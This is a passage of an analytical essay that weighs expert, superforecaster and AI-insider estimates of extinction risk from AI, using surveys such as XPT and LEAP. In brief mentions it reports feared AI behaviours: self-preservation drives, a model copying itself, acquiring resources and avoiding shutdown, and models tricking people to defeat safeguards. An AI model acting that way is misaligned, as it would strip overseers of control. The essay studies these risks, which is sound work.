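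Neither question mentions extinction. A future in which everyone lives well but humanity never achieves most of what it could have might count as "drastically less" valuable, and one respondent complained about this ambiguity. The 2021 medians therefore can't serve as a baseline for the summit's 25%.

Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk much like the first one above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. Answers across the whole survey ranged from about 2% to 98%. So many people in the field gave modest estimates, and at least one well-connected insider had overestimated how widely the worry was shared.

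Specialists who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about what the danger is. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) polled 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and the 75 who replied disagreed considerably about which kind of catastrophe was most likely.

### Field's two clusters

The main objection to citing specialists is that people go into AI safety because they are already worried. Field's survey is relevant to this objection because he asked specialists and other AI researchers the same questions.

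Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Most of the names came from papers at the NeurIPS conference, and he added around 100 PhD students and about 20 of his LinkedIn connections. The safety researchers came mostly from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also employed Field on the project and funded it.

Field then asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements, which he drew from objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates. The answers suggested two outlooks. Respondents who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn a badly behaved AI off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation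 and believe that researchers should take catastrophe seriously.

The two clusters group statements rather than people. Field linked two statements if their answers had a correlation of at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At the weakest links, answers to one statement account for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in answers to the other. Many respondents must hold some beliefs from each cluster.

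The widely quoted result is that 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the paper's tables). Yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Since the two figures total more than 100%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since an engineer can think the risk of bridge collapses is overstated and still expect bridge engineers to worry about it. But the 78% is the share of respondents who consider concern about catastrophic risks a professional duty, so a campaigner who cites it as the share of experts who fear catastrophe is misreading it.

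The table gives average agreement with seven of the statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
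| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages in the first column probably come from only seven safety researchers. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which is ten people at most, and every average in the column is a multiple of one-seventh. A group that small, drawn largely from one fellowship, can't represent the profession.

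If the pattern holds more widely, it weakens the specialists' claim to authority. Two of the largest gaps between the groups concern whether AGI is close and whether existing methods can produce it. Machine learning researchers are at least as expert on those questions as the safety specialists. The groups barely differ on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, an idea close to "instrumental convergence". Most respondents hardly knew that term, but 51% agreed with the idea.

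### Unfamiliarity and low concern

Field found that people who knew the safety literature less well were less concerned. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" correlated negatively (−0.23) with agreement that risks are overstated. He concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

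The correlation is weak, since familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. If Field calculated it over all respondents, some of it may come from the few safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried, and that part would be weak evidence about everyone else. In ESPAI's much larger sample, people who had barely thought about the subject were no less worried than respondents overall.

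Even a strong correlation between reading the safety literature and being worried would not show which came first. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers have read the literature. Twelve of them (60%) are worried, compared with 16 of the 80 who haven't read it (20%). Reading may have caused the difference. Perhaps a fifth of each group was worried to begin with, the readers were chosen at random, and reading alarmed eight who had been calm. It is also possible that nobody changed their mind, and that 28 researchers were worried all along, of whom 12 chose to read the literature, compared with eight of the 72 who weren't worried. A survey taken at one moment would give the same results in both cases.

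It is also possible that neither causes the other. Someone who expects AGI within ten years has a reason to read about its dangers and a separate reason to fear them.

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that extinction risk should be a global priority. This finding has the same problem, since the class may have taught them something alarming, or students who already expected AI to matter a great deal may have signed up for it.

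### How far self-selection could go

Suppose there are 100,000 machine learning researchers and 5% of them, or 5,000, are worried about extinction. In some period one in a thousand of the unworried moves into safety work, which makes 95 people. The worried move at 20 times that rate, one in fifty, which makes 100. The new field has 195 members and 51% of them are worried, ten times the share in the profession they came from, though none of them has learned anything. In general, if a share *w* of the profession is worried and the worried are *k* times as likely to join, the share of worried specialists is

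*wk* / (*wk* + 1 − *w*).

The profession they left hardly changes, because 4,900 of the 99,805 people who remain, or 4.9%, are worried. The departure of worried people does make the remaining researchers look calmer than they otherwise would, as defenders of the specialists sometimes point out. But when one group is hundreds of times larger than the other, nearly all of the distortion is in the smaller group.

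Twenty is an invented number, and a much smaller one would explain the summit's median. In ESPAI's 2024 round, about a quarter of researchers put the risk at 25% or more. If the 25 most worried of 100 such researchers were three times as likely to become specialists as the other 75, half of the resulting specialists would put the risk at 25% or more (3 × 25 = 75), as at the summit. The comparison is loose because the question was worded differently in the two surveys, but it is a modest assumption that people who believe in a danger are three times as likely as others to enter a field devoted to it.

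This simple model fails at the low end of the scale. It predicts that about one specialist in six, or about ten of the 59 at the summit, would still put the risk at 1% or less, but none did. Either people with very low estimates almost never enter the field (or appear on the summit's guest list), or they join and then raise their estimates.

In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Philip Trammell describes how people can also select themselves out gradually while they study. People who find the first argument for an unusual claim weak usually stop there, so mostly those it persuaded go on to hear the second. Suppose the case for AI danger has five steps, and at each one 80% of listeners are convinced and the rest drop out. Of those who reach the fifth step, 80% end up believing the whole case, but only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of people picked at random would believe it if they had to hear every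 step. Believers would notice that most people who had studied the matter in depth agreed with them, and that each dropout had rejected a step which four in five people accept. Both observations would be accurate whether or not the conclusion was true.

### Every specialism recruits the interested

Specialists reply that all expertise forms through self-selection. Nobody dismisses seismologists because they found earthquakes fascinating as students. If the people who study loss of control over AI for a living were relaxed about it, sceptics would surely cite that as reassurance, so they can't treat the specialists' worry as worthless.

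The comparison with seismology holds only partly. Seismologists who conclude that their region is safe still have jobs and earthquakes to study, but alignment researchers who conclude that the danger is negligible lose most of their reason to stay in the field. If they leave, the next survey of specialists won't include them.

The point about reassurance is stronger. Self-selection can explain why people in the field started out worried, but they then spend years studying the arguments and experiments. If close study tended to reassure people, some of them should report less worry, unless nearly everyone who was reassured has left. Their worry is therefore some evidence of danger, and it would be stronger evidence if someone tracked the people who leave.

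### Telling learning from self-selection

Views recorded before and after people study the subject would help, and a few small attempts exist.

Field ran a randomised experiment within his survey. Each respondent read one of four passages and rated the same nine statements before and afterwards. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Because the passages were assigned at random, readers' earlier opinions can't explain a difference between the groups. Concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, if scepticism were mostly due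 to never having heard the argument, we might expect Russell's clear statement of it to have had a larger effect.

Kestin and Soares found a larger shift after an event of about an hour. They polled their 89 audience members at Harvard before and after the event, at which Kestin put counterarguments to Soares. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Because the first poll came before the event, the event can't explain the audience's high starting point, which was much larger than the rise that followed.

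How people's estimates changed depended partly on what they already knew. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave estimates much like those of people who had read little. If study steadily increased worry, we would expect the well-read group to have given higher estimates, although newcomers who attend an evening talk about extinction are probably more worried than most newcomers.

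There was no comparison group, and an audience that has just heard a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The rise also doesn't show whether people's estimates became more accurate, since an equally persuasive sceptic might have lowered them.

Gates's interviews took longer than reading Field's passages and reached people who had not sought out the subject. In early 2022 Gates presented the standard arguments for AI risk to 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from conference submissions. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a lot for one conversation, if self-reports are reliable, and it suggests that exposure to the arguments can change the minds of researchers who would never have joined the field, though not necessarily by making them more worried.

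None of these attempts resembles becoming a specialist, which takes years. In a proper test, the organisers would recruit machine learning researchers regardless of their opinions, record their estimates, and pay a randomly chosen half to spend several months studying the safety literature and the best criticism of it. They would then question both halves again, including anyone who dropped out, because excluding dropouts would bring back the filter that Trammell describes. If studying raises worry, the half that studied should end up more worried than the other. If self-selection fully explains the specialists' worry, the two halves' estimates should remain similar, and only the people who were worried at the start should want to continue.

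Fellowships that train new safety researchers could run a cheaper study of how training changes estimates of extinction risk. They could ask every applicant for an estimate on the application form and again two years later, then compare those they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly turned down. Since both groups chose to apply, the comparison would show how training affects people who are already interested, but not how it would affect a typical NeurIPS author.

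## Superforecasters

Researchers who run forecasting tournaments choose superforecasters by score, mostly on questions unrelated to AI. Their estimates are therefore much less affected by the self-selection of worried people that makes alignment specialists' estimates hard to interpret. Superforecasters also don't depend on the field for a living. They have a track record, which Goldman thought might be a layperson's best evidence, though they earned it on other subjects.

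### The record behind the label

Much of the case for citing superforecasters rests on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Starting in the 1980s, he collected forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, on average, they did little better than crude rules such as assuming nothing would change, and were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders.

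Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and ceasefires, and the project scored their forecasts as the results came in. About the top 2% became the superforecasters. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says this work showed that ordinary people could match, and maybe beat, experts in some domains.

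But nearly all of this record comes from short-term questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, notes that in one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period more than 130 times as long. The paper also cites later research by Tetlock and others that is more favorable to experts than his 2005 book. On some kinds of question, experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead.

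Superforecasters lose their usual starting point as well. For a pandemic, a forecaster can look up how often plagues have killed on that scale and adjust for modern medicine. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that both groups in the XPT tournament handled such questions sensibly. For a severe pandemic that nobody had engineered, the experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he thinks the historical record could support either. They came apart over things that had never happened before. (On the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

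### How XPT worked

Tetlock's team looked for experts on the Effective Altruism Forum, among other places. Its call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, was open to anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and the team encouraged people who weren't sure they qualified to apply anyway. Participants had to spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would get between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how engaged and accurate they were.

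The 169 participants faced 59 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related matters, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Over four stages, participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams, where they compared and debated their forecasts and could revise them. Each team summarised its members' main arguments. To encourage participants to share what they knew, the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy.

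Rewarding accuracy is easier when a question resolves in a year or two than when it resolves in 2100. A common scoring method sets a forecaster's penalty at the square of the gap between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who said 3% gets a penalty of 0.03², or 0.0009, and someone who said 0.38% gets about 0.00001. Forecasters would have to wait 78 years for that small difference. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because the feedback comes so slowly.

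### Reciprocal scoring

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions came closest to the two groups' actual forecasts scored highest.

Forecasters can be scored on how well they predict what a group of careful people will conclude, in the hope that their best strategy is to work out the right answer themselves. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who score well at this also forecast well over short periods, but nobody knows whether that holds for distant events. If everyone in the group makes the same mistake, the forecaster who predicts that mistake scores highest.

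Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts, and within both groups people with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five AI experts, which is less than a tenth of the AI experts' overall median. If reciprocal scores track accuracy, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

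But the superforecasters led because they were better at predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters could have got that result by knowing how their friends think, without any special insight into AI.

Anyone with a high estimate is also at a disadvantage, because people tend to assume that others think more or less as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and guesses that both groups are near that will be far from their actual medians of 3% and 0.38%, and will score poorly whether or not 20% is a good estimate.

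In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people with strong fears about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run, and that only their long-range forecasts were extreme. Karger and colleagues interpret both findings as signs that people look for evidence to confirm their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. A milder reading is that worried people mostly talk to other worried people. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, said he had spent so long on LessWrong, a site where AI risk is a popular subject, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was hype.

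### What the two groups forecast

| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | Extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts | Catastrophe from AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The gap between AI experts and superforecasters is smaller for later dates. For extinction, the AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100. The 2030 ratio is weak evidence, since hardly anyone can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-100,000 chance. But the ratio for catastrophe also falls, from 35 to under six, so part of the disagreement is about how soon AI could do this much harm.

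These figures are easy to confuse with XPT's medians for extinction from any cause, which were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. Speaking from memory in his interview, Karger gave 6% and 1% as the AI figures.

The superforecasters' answers give little support to people who cite their 0.38% estimate as a reason to pay little attention to AI risk. They thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% to 0.074%), but about half as likely to cause a catastrophe (2.13% to 4%). Before and after the tournament, the organisers also asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything on these dangers. AI got the largest share every time except one, when the superforecasters put it second to nuclear weapons for the $50 billion. A small probability of extinction can still justify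 considerable spending, particularly if other people are spending little.

### Who counted as an expert, and who as a superforecaster

The organisers reported that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement, so the way the team recruited may well have raised the experts' estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues note that XPT's experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for all the extinction risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, as we'd expect if they came disproportionately from a community that worries about extinction in general. But the gap was much wider for AI, so a general tendency to worry can't be the whole explanation.

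The 42% figure covers experts in every field, and the share among the 30 or so AI experts could have been higher or lower. It also can't show that the meetups made anyone worried. People who study human extinction professionally will probably meet effective altruists anyway, because effective altruists do so much of the work on it.

McCluskey had a different complaint about the experts. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he dealt with. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, and the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from top laboratories, as well as biology graduate students and think-tank researchers. Still, if his experience was typical, the 3% is closer to the view of people who study existential risk than to that of people who build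 AI.

The arguments also disappointed McCluskey. Many superforecasters suspected that AI was going through another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He did make progress with one person, who had thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. XPT's results persuaded Alexander to lower his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%. He said McCluskey's account was his strongest reason for not deferring further.

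Not every participant thought the superforecasters were exceptional. One who had heard about the tournament from a blog believed that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, although he didn't have the forecasting record to qualify. He said that only about a third of his team joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant replied that most of the best discussions came in the later stages. A few such people among 88 would hardly change the median forecast, but they make the label less reliable.

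Some skilled forecasters give much higher estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong competition records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. That is far above XPT's 2.13%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later. Alexander suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Anyone who cites "the superforecasters" on AI is therefore citing one group of good forecasters, and another group might have given a much higher number.

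### Eight weeks of argument

After four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasion, both sides in the XPT held about the same views as when they started. Alexander wondered whether many participants had ever properly encountered the case for AI extinction risk, given how many other subjects they had to cover. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

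Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two subject experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and most had stood out for the quality of their arguments. The other 11 participants were safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom the team expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this second group. Because the team chose both groups for their opinions, the results can't be generalised to all superforecasters or AI experts.

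The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Between calls they argued on a private forum. Most of the sceptics also attended three question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

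They were forecasting whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" before 2100. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
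| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but this may not mean that the sceptics persuaded them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and only one credited a better understanding of the evidence on how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. A little convergence was likely in any case, because people chosen for extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones the next time.

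This is also some evidence against the idea that studying the arguments makes alignment specialists worried. The sceptics hadn't taken up the subject out of fear. They read the case for AI risk for weeks and could summarise it well, but their median estimate rose only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. If any careful person would reach the specialists' estimates after enough reading, we'd expect a bigger change. A defender of the specialists can reply that the researchers had picked people who had already heard much of the case in XPT and rejected it.

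### What they still disagreed about

Both sides expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by then, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance.

Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave one of 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing every person would remain difficult, and they were more confident that society would respond to the danger in time.

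Using a less severe definition of disaster did little to reduce the disagreement. The sceptics gave a median 1% chance, and the concerned group 32%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their forecasts were close only when the question covered a far longer period and more outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. One sceptic objected to being seen as unconcerned: "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

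A critic of the project said its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he feared, because he saw no reason to expect a takeover to ruin the economy or kill most of the population. If he is right, the sceptics could be correct about extinction and still underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

The team had hoped to find an event before 2030 that would settle part of the argument. The team and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

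Karger's account of the sceptics' answers helps to explain why it wouldn't narrow the gap more. They gave such a finding roughly a 1% chance and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For a sceptic with exactly those numbers to be consistent, her estimate without the finding, *x*, has to satisfy

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%,

which makes *x* about 0.09%. Whatever METR concludes, she will still be at 1% or less. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that a single question with a good chance of bringing the two sides together probably doesn't exist, because if it did they would already disagree less.

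The two groups' forecasts reflected habits of thought that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. A superforecaster's track record supports the sceptics' approach on questions about next year's elections, but it is much weaker support on the arrival of a new kind of intelligence, because nobody has a comparable record of forecasting that.

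Each side also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues rarely do so without a reason. But it again raises Goldman's worry about counting people whose opinions aren't independent.

### The gap in 2026

The institute's LEAP panel has a different kind of expert. For the first three waves in 2025, *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Policy specialists made up about a third of the experts and computer scientists less than a quarter. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

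The superforecasters and experts in LEAP mostly agree on the pace of AI progress. Where they differ, the experts tend to expect faster progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

In 2022, XPT's two groups also gave similar forecasts of how AI would do on standard tests by 2030, but they disagreed widely on whether AI would kill people in enormous numbers. The more recent agreement therefore doesn't show that the gap has narrowed since then.

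LEAP asked directly about harm in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. On the milder questions, the superforecasters were no longer less pessimistic than the experts, and they were somewhat more pessimistic about a major harm event by 2050. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. Both also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

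For a catastrophe, the experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI advances up to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's total risk of catastrophe to AI, and with slow progress about 30%.

LEAP's figures for each scenario can't be used as weights to average the 2% and the 10%, because they are forecasts of other people's opinions, much like the ones that reciprocal scoring rewards. In an earlier wave, the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for reality. An expert could be nearly certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" and equally certain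 that they will be wrong. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights of the wave give median catastrophe estimates for the experts but not for the superforecasters, so they don't show whether the widest gap in XPT has closed. The experts' estimate does look lower. XPT's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% with no assumption about the pace of progress, while LEAP's experts give only 10% even assuming rapid progress. Since AI has advanced a great deal in the meantime, the most likely explanation is that the institute asked a different set of experts, with more economists and policy analysts and perhaps fewer people who came to the subject because they feared extinction.

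## Leaders and staff of AI companies

Insiders can learn about models that their companies haven't released, while LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly judge AI by the released ones. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model more powerful than the ones it had just launched, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Some of OpenAI's staff knew how that model behaved in tests, which outsiders could only guess at.

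Early access to models is the main reason to ask insiders, but the large surveys mostly miss them, because ESPAI finds respondents through publications and the leading companies are publishing less. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* summarises an Axios investigation with more than two dozen sources, in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about whether anyone could contain the unreleased models. One researcher said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, which would defeat many current safeguards.

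Inside information helps most with short-term forecasts. Companies usually release some version of a new model before long, so an outsider estimating the risk by 2100 lacks only the latest evidence. Companies can also give outsiders access, as Anthropic did in October 2026 when it gave six researchers from METR the same access as employees. A security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people can't audit a company of that kind. Still, if inside information is the reason to listen to insiders, those six researchers should soon have some of it too.

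### Three statements in September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints his posts, in which he claimed that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over.

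Coxon gave no probability, and "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 50% one. He is also reporting what other people believe. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he had known OpenAI's staff for much longer. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he says his Anthropic colleagues really use the phrase "crunch time" about the next year or two. That is good evidence of how people talk in one workplace, but colleagues who talk like this every day are unlikely to have reached their views independently.

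Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thought the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, also backed Coxon, writing in a personal capacity. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* quotes Marks as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad" outcomes. This is broader than Hubinger's estimate, which covers only the killing of all humans.

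Coxon's deadline and Hubinger's are easy to confuse. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) gives Hubinger's figure as over 10% "this decade". That phrase suggests a deadline around 2030, but Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036.

Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, on 9 September. He had led alignment research at the company, where he worked from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and later worked on AI for the US government. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, made the same day, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

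Those numbers are for a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, not for extinction. Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and he wrote that "most people could die" if that happens. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) nevertheless describes him as backing a warning of extinction.

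The 15% includes the first year's 4%. If that year passes safely, the risk over the other two is (0.15 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 11.5%, which is about 6% a year. Christiano therefore seems to expect the danger to grow, though he said the figures only conveyed roughly how big he thinks the problem is. He also called them "all-things-considered" estimates, a phrase forecasters tend to use when they have already allowed for other people's opinions. If he meant it that way, averaging his number with his colleagues' numbers partly counts their opinions twice.

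### What they learned on the inside

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger claimed to have seen a model that could kill everyone. Coxon told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now, and that the worst current models can do is hack into systems and damage infrastructure. He and Hubinger fear a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Hubinger said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, and company staff are well placed to judge that. But the claim that fast progress could lead to everyone's death rests on arguments anybody can read, and working at Anthropic doesn't make someone a better judge of them.

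It is also hard to tell how much of an insider's worry comes from working at the company. Hubinger is a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was warning about extinction long before Anthropic existed, so he may well have been worried before he joined Anthropic.

Christiano could be a more informative case, because Semafor describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. A warning from someone with that reputation is more surprising than one from a lifelong pessimist. Readers who commented on his statement disagreed about the reputation. One remembered him as an optimistic counterweight to people sounding the alarm, and another thought that was true only within the AI safety community. The reasons he gave were largely public, such as recent incidents of AI agents misbehaving and OpenAI's prediction that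 it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. According to *AI #194*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, Christiano has since spoken of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". *AI #194* also links the wider change of mood to a report by METR.

### Twelve interviews out of 22

Palisade Research's interviews on frominside.ai include a few more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high". Others give no number. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, for example, thinks nobody knows whether AI will cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

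According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges in its FAQ that its sample, found through its own contacts and weighted towards safety staff, isn't representative. Palisade also says there that it broadly agrees with Coxon. The 12 interviews released so far include one former Anthropic employee, Jeffrey Ladish, but no current ones, although Anthropic staff caused most of September's alarm.

A dozen worried people would be easy to find even in a profession where few people were worried. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% of 1,489 researchers, or about 760 people, put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If only one in 20 had been that worried, there would still have been 74 to choose from. To learn how common Irving's or Nanda's view is, a viewer would need to know how many people Palisade asked, how many declined and why, and whether the ten unreleased interviews differ from the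 rest.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people give than for a count of who stays and who leaves. Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight, while Nanda stays at Google DeepMind to reduce the risk. Counting everyone who stays as reassured would include Nanda, although his estimate of the risk is at least as high as the median in ESPAI.

### Leaders, including those who disagree

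Leaders of AI companies have given figures too, though often for vaguer events.

| Person | Position | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
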